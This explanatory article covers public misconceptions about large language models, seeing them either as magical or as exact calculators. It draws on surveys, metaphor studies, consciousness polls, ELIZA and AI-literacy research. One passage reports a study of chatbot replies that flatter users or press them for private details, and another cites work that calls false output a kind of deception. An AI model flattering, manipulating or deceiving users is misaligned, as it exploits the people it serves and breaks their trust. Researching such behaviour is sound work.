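# Magical or strictly deterministic: public misconceptions of large language models and what researchers understand

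## What are the two mistaken pictures of a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on LLMs. People write to them in ordinary sentences through a chat window, and use them for letters, translations, computer programs, homework and accounts. Two mistaken beliefs about these models cause a good deal of trouble. One is that a model understands whatever a person means, as if by magic. The other is that it is as exact and repeatable as a calculator.

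Suppose a self-employed electrician photographs a shoebox of receipts, uploads the pictures to a chatbot and asks it to total them "the way I usually do it". She expects two very different things. One is that the chatbot will work out what her usual way is, which might mean leaving out sales tax, splitting the phone bill between home and work, or counting only what a client will pay back. The other is that the total will be right to the penny, and the same if she asks again tomorrow. A human bookkeeper could learn her usual way after a few months on the job, and a pocket calculator could add the amounts correctly every time, though it couldn't read the receipts.

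### Magic and ordinary software

In the magical picture, the model understands any request, and wording and missing details hardly matter. Users who hold this picture don't expect the model to be bad at any kind of task, think nobody could explain its failures, and don't ask how it works. In the interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), a study of what people choose to tell chatbots, one participant attributed ChatGPT's replies to "some kinds of magic I don't know". She was using it to revise her résumé, which didn't require her to know how it worked.

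In the ordinary-software picture, programmers wrote the chatbot's rules and its answers are stored in a database. Another participant in those interviews thought that ChatGPT broke his question into keywords and would then "start searching in their database". According to the essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025), people with this view also believe that faults come from mistakes in the code, that a clever person can find them by reading the code carefully, and that once fixed, they stay fixed. They expect the same input to give the same output, and they think that if you write down beforehand what you want, you can get software that does it.

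These beliefs are sensible, and they are mostly true of payroll systems and spreadsheets. In the Communications of the ACM post *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination*, the computer scientist Ted Selker traces the expectation back to the first uses of computers, calculating trajectories and adding up accounts. People still expect computers to be accurate and specific because they were used for that kind of work for decades.

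People explain and predict how a technology behaves with informal accounts like these, which psychologists and designers call folk theories. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) points out that researchers and policymakers hold them too, often alongside a correct technical account. Lin argues that a folk theory usually starts from something real about the system and then exaggerates it into a description of the whole. Recognizing where the exaggeration happens requires a rough idea of how the system works.

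### How a model is made and how it writes

Training starts with more text than anyone could read. FineWeb, a public collection, has about 11 trillion words, which would take over 85,000 years to read at a normal pace, according to the essay on bosses. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token from the start of a passage. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the predictions are close to random. After each round, the training software, rather than a person, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, so that the real continuation would have received a slightly higher probability.

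This stage, pretraining, produces a model that continues documents. It can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a quarrel, but it is at best a rudimentary assistant. So developers train it again, on examples of instructions with good responses and on feedback from people about which of several responses is better. Lin argues that this post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not just a layer of manners on top of a neutral core. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that pretraining teaches the network to simulate all sorts of characters, and post-training refines one of them, a helpful Assistant. Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of the explanation but unsure how much it explains. The company describes such systems as "grown" rather than programmed like normal software.

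When someone types a question, the model takes in the whole conversation so far as tokens and computes a next-token distribution, which is a probability for every token that could come next. After "she turned", the token for "right" might get a large probability, "around" and "back" smaller ones, and "purple" almost none. Separate software then chooses one token, usually by sampling, which means choosing at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the calculation runs again. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

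A classroom game shows how a model can answer the same question differently. In *Demystifying the oracle*, Eugenio Tufino (2026) built a short version of Twenty Questions in which the instructions tell the model that it is thinking of an object but don't name one. In one game, played with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the player established that the object was man-made and asked whether it was relatively small. The model said yes, and the game ended at a lamp. The player then went back to that question and asked it again sixteen times, each time with exactly the same conversation before it. The model answered yes fourteen times and no twice. When the player continued from one of the no answers, the game led to a car a few questions later.

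Teachers who tried the game kept asking how the model decides which object to pick at the beginning. It doesn't have to pick one, because each answer only has to fit the text already on the page. Sixteen samples can't show what the network was computing inside, and it may well have leaned towards small household objects from the start, but nothing committed it to a lamp. The students had a better question. They asked why the model keeps getting their physics exercises right if it chooses at random. Tufino's answer is that a well-posed exercise puts nearly all the probability on one line of working, so the random choice hardly matters. Someone who only asks questions like that could use a chatbot for months and reasonably conclude that it always gives the same answer.

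### The model and the product around it

Strictly speaking, people chat with a larger system that contains a language model. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, uses the phrase "bare-bones LLM" for the function that turns a sequence of tokens into a probability distribution, and notes that this function does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. The simplest such system needs an inner loop, which keeps sampling tokens until a reply is complete, and an outer loop, which alternates between the user's turn and the machine's. Commercial products also add standing instructions that the user never sees, web search, stored notes about the user, tools for running programs, and filters that check inputs and outputs. This whole assembly is the deployed system, but people also call it an LLM, which adds to the confusion.

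The difference matters for the electrician's phrase "the way I usually do it". The model's weights do not change while she chats, and the model retains nothing between calls. As Tufino explains, the app creates the impression of continuity by storing the conversation and sending it again each time. Her usual method can therefore reach the model only as text the product supplies, such as an earlier message, a saved note or last year's spreadsheet. With such text, the model's guess may be very good, but without it the model will probably still produce a plausible way of doing expenses that is somebody else's. This limit isn't mysterious, since a new bookkeeper wouldn't know her method either, but a new bookkeeper would be more likely to ask about it.

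The model can produce the sum in two ways. It may write the digits token by token, as it writes everything else, or it may write a short program, which an ordinary computer runs, and then report the result. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT using the second method for "some data-analysis tasks". The total looks much the same either way.

Whether a model works out an answer unaided or runs code can matter a lot. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several models on adding two random numbers, with a hundred problems at every length from one digit to a hundred, and accepted only exact answers. All the models that worked unaided fell well short of perfect as the numbers grew, and most were already making some mistakes at twenty digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could execute code did better because it usually computed the sum with a few lines of Python. Hongkun Yu (2026),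 in *Evaluating Prompting and Execution-Based Methods for Deterministic Computation in LLMs*, found the same split on a set of artificial exact-computation tasks. Ordinary prompting reached only moderate accuracy on the tasks that involved sequences, while having the model write a program for an interpreter to run gave perfect scores.

A chatbot may still total a shoebox of receipts correctly despite both results. The models in the addition test date from 2025 or earlier, stronger ones have replaced them, and receipts don't have twenty-digit amounts. But with receipts too, the exactness comes from conventional software inside the product, which adds up whatever numbers the model gives it. If the model misreads a receipt or guesses wrong about the phone bill, the total will be wrong even though the software added correctly.

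Other behaviour that users attribute to "the AI" also belongs to the product. Lin describes how the official app of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 adds filters that can interrupt or overwrite a reply on a politically sensitive subject. A user who watches a half-written answer disappear has seen the filter, though some of the censorship is in the model's weights and would remain if the filter were removed. Tools can change what a system can do just as sharply. On a set of genomics questions, Lin reports, a model with access to public biological databases scored 0.83 out of 1, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. So "it only predicts the next word" is a poor guide to what a product can do, even though it is a fair description of the model inside it. Shanahan, whose earlier writing people often quote in support of the "only", has said that he did not mean it that way.

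### Deterministic, predictable, specified, reliable

People who say that a computer is dependable tend to mean four things at once. A process is *deterministic* if it gives the same output whenever its whole input and state are the same. It is *predictable* if a person can tell in advance what the output will be like. It is *specified* if it follows rules that someone wrote down. It is *reliable* if its output is correct or acceptable in a high and known share of cases. A pocket calculator is all four, which is probably why the four feel like one property.

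Determinism and predictability are separate properties. The routine that shuffles the cards in a phone game takes a starting number, called a seed, and computes a long string of digits from it. The same seed gives the same digits every time, yet someone who sees only the digits will struggle to guess the next one. Conversely, nobody can predict a single throw of a fair die, but anyone can predict that six thousand throws will give about a thousand sixes. Carl Hoefer writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* that, for forecasters like us, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". Chaotic systems obey fixed laws but can't be predicted by any forecaster with finite powers, and parts of a world without such laws might be easy to predict.

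The other two properties are just as independent. A spreadsheet with a wrong formula is deterministic, specified and, once you know about the error, entirely predictable, but it gives the wrong total every month. An office could write down a rule that a coin toss decides which invoices to pay. That procedure would be fully specified, but its results would not be repeatable, predictable or good. A friend who always turns up late is predictable but has none of the other properties. A chess master predictably beats beginners almost every time, though the moves are hard to predict, no two games are quite the same, and no rulebook would let the rest of us do it.

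A language model's network turns tokens into probabilities by plain arithmetic, which is deterministic in principle, though the way real hardware does the arithmetic complicates this. The product then usually adds a random draw on purpose. People specified only a small part of the model's behaviour. They wrote the training code and the standing instructions, but nobody wrote a rule for interpreting "the way I usually do it". The form of a reply is easy to predict (fluent, polite, with a total at the bottom), but the figure next to the total is harder to predict. Reliability has to be measured task by task. Removing the randomness would not make the model reliable, because a model that always makes the same choice can make the same mistake every time.

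Researchers do not all use these words in the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering and uses "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It defines predictability more narrowly than above, as a match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. The paper also points out that a success rate alone cannot distinguish a system that fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often at random. If a chatbot gets only the foreign receipts wrong, the user can check just those, but if it gets one receipt in ten wrong at random, the user has to check them all.

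### What is true in each picture

There is a lot of truth in the magical picture. Current systems can handle vague, misspelt and half-finished requests on a far wider range of subjects than any earlier software, and serious people disagree about whether to call this understanding. Nobody can fully explain it, and *Assistant axis* says that even those who shape the Assistant "don't fully know" who it is. The mistake is to conclude that the limits are inexplicable too, because several have ordinary explanations. The model cannot use a fact that is neither in its weights nor in the text before it, and a request that leaves many continuations open will get different ones on different days.

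The ordinary-software picture is right that a language model involves no magic. Every step is computation on an ordinary computer, people wrote the programs that train and run the network, and the product around it may well include a real search engine, database and calculator. The idea that the model stores answers is also partly right, since Lin notes that models can reproduce snippets of their training text, especially boilerplate and famous passages. OpenAI says in *Approach to data and AI* that its models are "learning machines, not databases", and on its help pages that they keep no copies of their training text. This is a fair description of the file's format, because the file contains weights rather than documents, but the company's further assurance that ChatGPT does not "copy and paste" is too comforting given the snippets Lin describes. Most output is still a new combination, and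 someone who thinks it is retrieved text will trust a made-up reference because they assume it was copied from a real source.

This picture is most misleading about repairs. If the electrician's old accounting program mishandled mileage, a programmer could find the faulty line, correct it and test the correction. A model that mishandles mileage has no such line. Developers can train it further until the error stops appearing in their tests, but *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* stresses that this shows only that the error has stopped for the requests they tried. A differently worded request may bring the error back.

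## What do people think happens when a chatbot answers?

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. Two thirds chose an explanation that would suit ordinary software, with 45% saying that it looks up the exact answer in a database and 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the most accurate option, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". The remaining 6% thought that a human in the background writes each answer.

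The pollsters weighted the sample to match the adult population and gave a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Their write-up focused on attitudes to AI, but they released the whole dataset, and the education researcher Punya Mishra discussed the questions about how chatbots work in a blog post, *How do people think AI works?* (2026). About 30% of the sample used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. While 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, people did much worse on questions about how chatbots do this.

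| Question | Most accurate answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What is the AI doing when it responds? | Guessing which words should come next: 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database: 45%. Following a script of prewritten responses: 21%. A human writes each answer: 6% |
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write: 33%. People typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
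| What does "hallucination" mean? | The AI makes things up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%. Too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

College graduates and frequent users did better than others on the question of how AI learns to write. The youngest adults were the most likely to answer it correctly, while older people tended to choose the answer about programmers and their rules. But using a chatbot made almost no difference to what people thought happens when one answers. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, nearly the same as in the whole sample. On the hallucination question, people who don't use chatbots did slightly better than those who do, by 52% to 49%.

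Gaps that small are well within the margin of error, so they don't show that users know less. But if using a chatbot taught people how it works, regular users would have scored clearly higher. They didn't, which is unsurprising because a chat window looks the same whether a database or a neural network is behind it, and getting a good recipe from a chatbot doesn't show someone how it was produced. People can, however, learn from the news that AI companies train on huge amounts of text.

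### How far the poll can be trusted

The pollsters wrote the answer options, so respondents didn't have to come up with the word "database" themselves. The four shares on the main question also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "I don't know", even though four in ten respondents had never used a chatbot. Someone with no opinion would probably pick whatever sounds most like a computer. *How do people think AI works?* counts 72% of the public as wrong on this question, but some of them had no belief about it before they were asked.

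Careless answers are a smaller problem. On the easy question about what chatbots are for, 5% said they mainly play video games and 5% said they control robots, so the 6% who chose the hidden human writer may be mostly people who weren't paying attention. That 6% also hardly varied between groups of people, which fits this explanation. Suppose everyone who chose the human writer clicked at random, and random clickers spread evenly over the four options. Then 24% of the sample clicked at random, and removing them still leaves the database well ahead, with 39 points to 22 for word prediction and 15 for the script.

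It is sometimes fair to describe a chatbot as a database. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and many people encounter language models mainly through search engines. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Looking up the answer to a question was also the most common use of AI among the tasks listed in YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026). There, 60% said they had used AI for this, compared with 40% who had used it to clarify a complex topic. If you type a question into a search box and get a paragraph with links beside it, you can reasonably say that the machine looked something up.

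The "exact answer" part is still wrong. Even when the product searches, the model writes the reply from the search results, and it can garble a good source or invent something to fill a gap. "Guessing what words should come next" leaves out the search and "looking up the exact answer" leaves out the model, so a respondent who pictured a search followed by some rewriting had no option to choose. It would be useful to know how many of the 45% would have chosen a fifth option that mentioned both.

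The question about how AI learns has a similar flaw. People did write example answers for many models during post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the 23% who said that people typed in answers were describing a real step but overstating its role. The 33% who said that programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and the 21% who said that the answers are prewritten, are harder to defend, because web search doesn't justify either belief. These two figures, though much lower than the famous 45%, are better evidence that people think of chatbots as ordinary software.

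The hallucination question largely tests vocabulary. People can know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing the technical term for it. Anyone who hasn't met the term will guess from its ordinary meaning, and "creates images in its mind" is a good guess. *How do people think AI works?* nevertheless takes the result to mean that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up. Researchers don't agree on the term either. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues class the same false or misleading output as a "banal" kind of deceptive behaviour, which suggests something different to a newcomer.

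### What people say without a list to choose from

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. Participants answered in their own words, completing a sentence that began "AI is like" and giving a reason. The researchers recruited about a thousand people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They told participants that they cared about how people were thinking, not about accuracy. After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, they had nearly 11,800 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into twenty.

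No single comparison dominated. The most common were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Another 5% compared AI to a library or encyclopedia. In total, 14% compared it to a source of stored information (a search engine, library or encyclopedia) without prompting, while 45% chose the database from Searchlight's list. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that many people accept the database when a pollster offers it but wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

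Some participants had detailed theories. One described a system in which all the data is "tied to key words", so that using a keyword pulls up everything with that tag. The interviewee in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* who thought ChatGPT broke his question into keywords had almost the same theory. Another participant called AI "a computer predicting the next word", which is correct, and a third compared it to an uncle who is right half the time.

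Openly magical comparisons were rare. Genies, wizards and fortune tellers made up 4% of the answers, gods 1%, and fairy godmothers and other figures from folklore another 1%. This 6% is not a count of people who think that AI can read their minds, since one participant chose the genie for its consequences, because it "can create positive and negative things". The person who chose a fairy godmother, "there to help you with whatever you need", was closer to the magical picture. People can also expect magic but describe it in ordinary words. The participant who said that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer" expects more than any professor could deliver.

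It is just as hard to count the people who think of a chatbot as a calculator. Cheng and colleagues grouped calculators with other tools, such as hammers, car engines and Swiss Army knives, so not all of the 10% who named a tool were thinking of exactness. One person who named a calculator, "a very smart scientific calculator with access to the internet", added that the output may come out in the wrong format and need adjusting.

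The metaphors became more human-like over the months of the study. Cheng and colleagues measured this by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". A comparison to a teacher counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is far more natural than "it is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%, and a similar score for warmth rose by 41%, while the score for competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to a computer or a search engine became less common, and comparisons to an assistant, a teacher or a friend became more common. The scores are based on wording, and someone who calls AI a teacher may only mean that it explains things well.

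People's drift away from the search engine metaphor in 2024 is compatible with so many choosing the database in 2025, because a metaphor can describe what a thing is like to deal with without describing how it works. Someone can find a chatbot as friendly and helpful as a good librarian and also believe that it looks up the answer, as a librarian would.

It is also unclear whether people had chatbots in mind, since the question was about "AI". In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, while search engines had 3%. Even then, most people first thought of something other than a chatbot. A participant who compared AI to the Terminator for Cheng and colleagues in 2023 may have been thinking of films.

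### When the answer makes no sense

How people explain a chatbot's breakdown can reveal more about their beliefs than a definition or a metaphor, because ordinary answers fit almost any theory of how it works. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had twenty people use ChatGPT 3.5, exposed them to meaningless replies, and interviewed them about the experience. Participants with a computer science background or a lot of practice with language models saw the nonsense as an error. Novices saw it as something the model was doing of its own accord.

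The same replies also changed what participants thought ChatGPT was. They had found it soothing and polite, but afterwards some saw it as an obscure "alien" and others as a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity. This was a small interview study of a model that is now several generations old, and current models seldom produce outright gibberish, so the study can't show how many people would react this way today. It does show how quickly a person's view of a chatbot can change. People who don't know how a chatbot can suddenly start producing nonsense may naturally assume it did so on purpose.

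In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) interpret this result as showing that experienced users can dismiss the nonsense as a machine error and carry on, while novices have no such explanation for it. That seems right, though the nonsense isn't quite an error if "error" means a fault in the code that somebody could find and fix. The model produces nonsense and sensible text by the same process, one token at a time. Some experienced users may therefore have stopped thinking of the model as magical but now mistake it for ordinary software. Twenty interviews about how people reacted can't show which users made this mistake.

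Ammari and colleagues' data show how people behave when a chatbot gives a bad answer. They collected 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024, and looked for what predicted whether a student would return the following week. The best positive predictor was an apology from ChatGPT, ahead of every measure of tasks completed. Having to reword prompts and ask for clarification predicted that students would be less likely to return. The students needn't have believed that ChatGPT was sorry, even though an apology contains no information about whether the next answer will be better and someone who saw ChatGPT as a database would have little reason to want one. People respond to courtesy from machines without deciding to, which is one reason why behaviour is a poor guide to belief. The sample was also small and there was no experiment,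 so the result may simply reflect that students who cared enough to complain received more apologies and were more likely to return.

People also differ over who is responsible for a bad answer. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants looked at eleven scenarios, each with a neutral reply and a manipulative one, which might flatter the user or press for private details. When asked who was responsible for the manipulation, some named the company and its developers, some named the model itself, and some named the user. Participants often described the responsibility as shared or unclear. These answers suggest that at least some participants see the model as an actor that shares the blame, since people who thought of it simply as a program somebody wrote would be expected to blame the developers almost entirely.

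### Do people think that it is conscious?

Surveys about AI consciousness appear to contradict each other. A review article, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, cites a study in which most US participants attributed at least some consciousness to language models, and those more familiar with AI attributed more. The technology site TweakTown reported a similar result under the headline *Most people believe AIs like ChatGPT have some kind of 'consciousness'*. But *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public thinks it unlikely that any current AI system has experiences.

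A survey in May 2024 covered 825 US adults, a sample that matched the national population, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The questionnaire described subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one can see, hear, and feel pleasure or pain. It then asked how likely it was that an AI system with such experience already existed. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. Both groups expected the likelihood to grow. The public's median estimate was 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100, while the researchers' was 25% and 70%.

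Most of the contradiction comes from where one sets the threshold for belief. A median of 5% means that at least half the public gave a probability of 5% or more. A majority therefore think AI consciousness is at least possible today, but only a small minority think it more likely than not. The same answers could produce both the headline about what most people believe and the finding that the public is sceptical. The averages were higher than the medians, at 16% for the public and 12% for the researchers, because a minority in both groups gave high figures.

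Dreksler and colleagues found a larger difference when they asked which jobs an AI could do as well as a person without having any experiences. Most of the public thought an AI would need experiences to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No task on the list got that answer from a majority of the researchers. Someone who holds the public's view and finds it helpful to tell a chatbot about a divorce has a reason to suspect that the chatbot has experiences, but most researchers would not see its helpfulness as a reason to think so.

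People are more evenly divided over whether chatbots have intentions than over whether they have experiences. In September 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 353 Americans about their main AI assistant, and 37% said that it probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said that it doesn't, and 16% were unsure. The margin of error was nearly seven points. Verasight titled the result *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, but a title saying that more than a third think they do would have been equally fair.

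People who tick "has intentions" in a survey may mean very little by it, just as people say that a car doesn't want to start. *The Embodied Hijack*, an article on why people see minds in machines, cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledge don't have them. They do so most readily when the system produces language and responds to what they type. A survey answer can reflect a way of talking, an impression or a considered belief, and only the last would be a misconception.

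Whether a chatbot seems conscious to people depends heavily on how it writes. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, an earlier survey of reactions to chatbot dialogue found that a model seemed more conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion than when it displayed knowledge. The same cue could raise one person's estimate and lower another's. Companies largely decide how their chatbots talk about themselves, so such a survey may partly measure the companies' current choices.

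### Use and trust in Britain

British data are more recent and deal specifically with chatbots. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. They asked how far people trust what chatbots tell them, though not how chatbots work. The trust question is a fair test of whether people treat a chatbot as a calculator.

Each participant rated how much they trusted the accuracy of a chatbot's information on two of six topics. Between 63% and 71% trusted it at least "somewhat" on elections, health, legal matters, climate change and public services, but only 38% did on personal relationships. Far fewer trusted it "very much", with 16% on elections, 18% on health and 24% on climate change, the highest of the six topics. These answers suggest that the public does not think chatbots are exact in the way a calculator is.

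People also trusted chatbots less than online search on every topic, and less than experts, though more than newspapers and television and much more than social media. This seems inconsistent with the belief that a chatbot looks up the exact answer, since people would then have little reason to trust it less than a search engine. It seems more likely that people pick the database when asked about the mechanism and rely on experience or hearsay when asked about trust than that the British understand chatbots better than the Americans in the Searchlight poll.

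Enock and Margetts found that regular users were much more trusting. The odds of trusting a chatbot were three to four and a half times as high for people who used one every week as for everyone else, after allowing for age, gender, education and politics. Experience may build trust, or people who trust chatbots may use them more, and a single survey can't separate the two. In the American poll, regular users were no better informed than others about what happens when a chatbot answers. If that is also true in Britain, which nobody has shown, regular users' extra trust there doesn't come from a better understanding.

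Weekly users also rated how human-like their conversations feel. The most common answer was "slightly" (45%), followed by "moderately" (36%), "not at all" (12%) and "completely" (5%). These answers describe a feeling, and a person can answer "moderately" while being quite sure that the chatbot isn't conscious.

The participants were more comfortable with computers than the general population. They came from Prolific, 59% had a university degree, and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, cited by Enock and Margetts. The trust figures are probably also higher than they would be for the general population, because users trust chatbots more than non-users do.

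### Would it give the same answer again?

None of these surveys reports a question about whether a chatbot would always give the same output for the same input. The claim that the public expects this strict determinism is therefore an inference from other answers. Someone who thinks a chatbot reads from a script, or looks up an exact answer in a database, should expect the same reply each time. On the main Searchlight question, 66% of US adults chose one of those two explanations.

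This figure is probably too high. People seldom work out what their theories imply, and those who picture a database may not expect the same answer every time, since people have seen a search engine's results change from one week to the next. Rules for how to write, like the rules of grammar, don't determine what gets written either. Only the script option clearly implies a fixed reply, and 21% chose it. The figure may also miss people who correctly pick word prediction but assume that the machine will always make the same guess. The share of Americans who expect a chatbot to repeat itself could therefore be a fifth or two thirds, and the poll can't narrow that range.

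A pollster could easily ask people directly whether two users who type the same sentence into the same chatbot at the same moment will get the same words, the same information in different words, or different information. The middle option matters because a yes-or-no question would misclassify people who expect the wording to vary but the facts to stay the same, which is a reasonable view and often correct.

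The published percentages also don't show how many people hold both the magical picture and the software picture. Searchlight asked about mechanisms, Cheng and colleagues about metaphors, and Dreksler and colleagues about experience, and each surveyed different people. The Americans who chose the database and those who compared AI to a genie could be separate groups, or they could overlap considerably.

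## How can people expect one machine to be both magical and exact?

People tend to assume that anything able to hold a conversation understands them, and that machines are accurate. Psychologists have mostly studied these two tendencies separately, and much of their work predates ChatGPT. A chatbot is a machine that holds a conversation, so the same person can make both assumptions about it.

### ELIZA and what the listener adds

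In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which many people regard as the first chatbot. It replied to sentences that people typed on a typewriter connected to a distant computer. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum intended it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and didn't set out to invent a chatbot.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's whole method in a few pages. The program searches the user's sentence for keywords from a list of no more than about fifty and picks the one with the highest rank. A template attached to that keyword cuts the sentence into pieces, and another rule joins some of them to a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA finds "you" and "me", keeps the word between them and replies "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with a nonsense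 word in place of "hate". If it finds no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark.

ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. People made the same assumption about ELIZA and credited it with knowledge and insight that, Weizenbaum pointed out, they had supplied themselves. Some were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human.

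Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program's workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks "I could have written that". He published his description of ELIZA partly to bring this about.

ELIZA fits the picture of ordinary software, since a person wrote all its rules, yet it gave people the impression that it understood them. Its replies also varied, which a user could have taken as a sign of thought, but the variety came from a counter. For each template, the program tracked which reply it had used last and moved on to the next, so someone who typed the same sentence twice would usually get two different replies.

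Explaining how a language model works does less to dispel its magic than explaining ELIZA did. A patient reader of Weizenbaum's paper could work out ELIZA's replies by hand. "It predicts the next token" correctly describes what a language model does, but it doesn't enable anyone to explain why the model gave such an apt reply about their divorce, and hardly anyone who hears it will think they could have written the program.

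### Do people who know less find AI more magical?

Weizenbaum's remark implies that people who know how AI works should find it less magical. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested this idea in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, and also looked at whether people who find AI magical are keener to use it. They defined AI literacy as objective knowledge, so they tested people rather than asking them how much they knew. One test had 25 multiple-choice questions about where companies use algorithms, how the technology works, good practice and regulation. For the other, the researchers chose 17 questions from sets that Claude and ChatGPT had written.

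Researchers found in most of their studies that people who knew less about AI were keener on it. Most people expect the opposite. In four polls conducted before those studies, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose the better informed.

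Tully and colleagues compared AI literacy and enthusiasm for AI across 27 countries. They measured enthusiasm using an Ipsos survey from late 2021, averaging the shares of people who agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier. For literacy, they used an index of each country's AI "talent". A country with twice the talent score of another had, on average, about six percentage points less enthusiasm. The gap shrank to under four points when the researchers allowed for differences in human development, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

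This comparison is the weakest part of their evidence. The talent index counts AI job titles, online programming activity and coursework, so it measures a country's AI profession better than what ordinary residents know. The Ipsos survey also took place a year before ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't measure opinions of ChatGPT.

The tests of individuals are more convincing. The researchers showed 234 undergraduates a sample of ChatGPT's writing and asked how far they would use such a tool for four assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it at all to handing in its text unchanged. Students who got ten fewer questions right on the literacy test scored about half a point higher on this scale. In another study, of 401 people recruited online, those with lower literacy scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. This held after the researchers allowed for general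 knowledge, desire for independence and readiness to adopt new technology.

To test whether seeing AI as magical helped explain the link, Tully and colleagues asked 1,006 people, chosen to match the US population, how far they agreed with seven statements, including that AI "seems like wizardry". Participants also said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for five jobs, such as designing a business plan or coming up with a funny story. For each extra correct answer on the test, preference for the AI was 0.10 points lower and agreement that AI is magical was 0.09 points lower, both on seven-point scales. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between test scores and preference for AI could run through perceived magic. The estimate was between 0.01 and 0.03 of the 0.10 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance but leaves most of the link unexplained.

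Another study, with 1,000 participants, added questions about awe, such as whether thinking about AI gives people goosebumps. Tully and colleagues proposed that people who know less see AI as more magical, which fills them with awe and makes them more interested in AI products. The whole link between knowledge and interest in this study was only 0.04 points per test question. The proposed chain accounted for between 0.02 and 0.05 points, which is at least half of the link.

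The participants who knew less about AI also rated it as less capable of jobs such as driving a car or writing a news article, and they feared it more. People in these studies could therefore find AI magical without thinking it was all-powerful. Believing that a chatbot understands any request goes further than feeling the wonder that Tully and colleagues measured, and people who feel that wonder may not hold that belief.

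In the last study, the researchers compared tasks that seem to need human qualities with tasks that don't. They wrote ten pairs, each from a single line of work. In journalism, for instance, they paired writing an opinionated editorial with checking facts and sources. Each of the 1,006 participants saw only one kind of task. People who knew less were again more willing to use AI for tasks like the editorial, by 0.12 points per test question, but they were less willing to use it for tasks like fact-checking, by 0.08 points. This reversal suggests that low scorers don't simply like AI better. It fits the theory that ignorance makes AI attractive mainly where it seems to be doing something only a person could do.

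Tully and colleagues acknowledge that they measured participants' AI literacy but didn't try to change it, for instance by teaching half of them how AI works. Learning about AI may well reduce the sense of magic. But people who are hard to impress may also be more inclined to find out how things work, in which case a lesson would do little to make AI seem less magical to everyone else.

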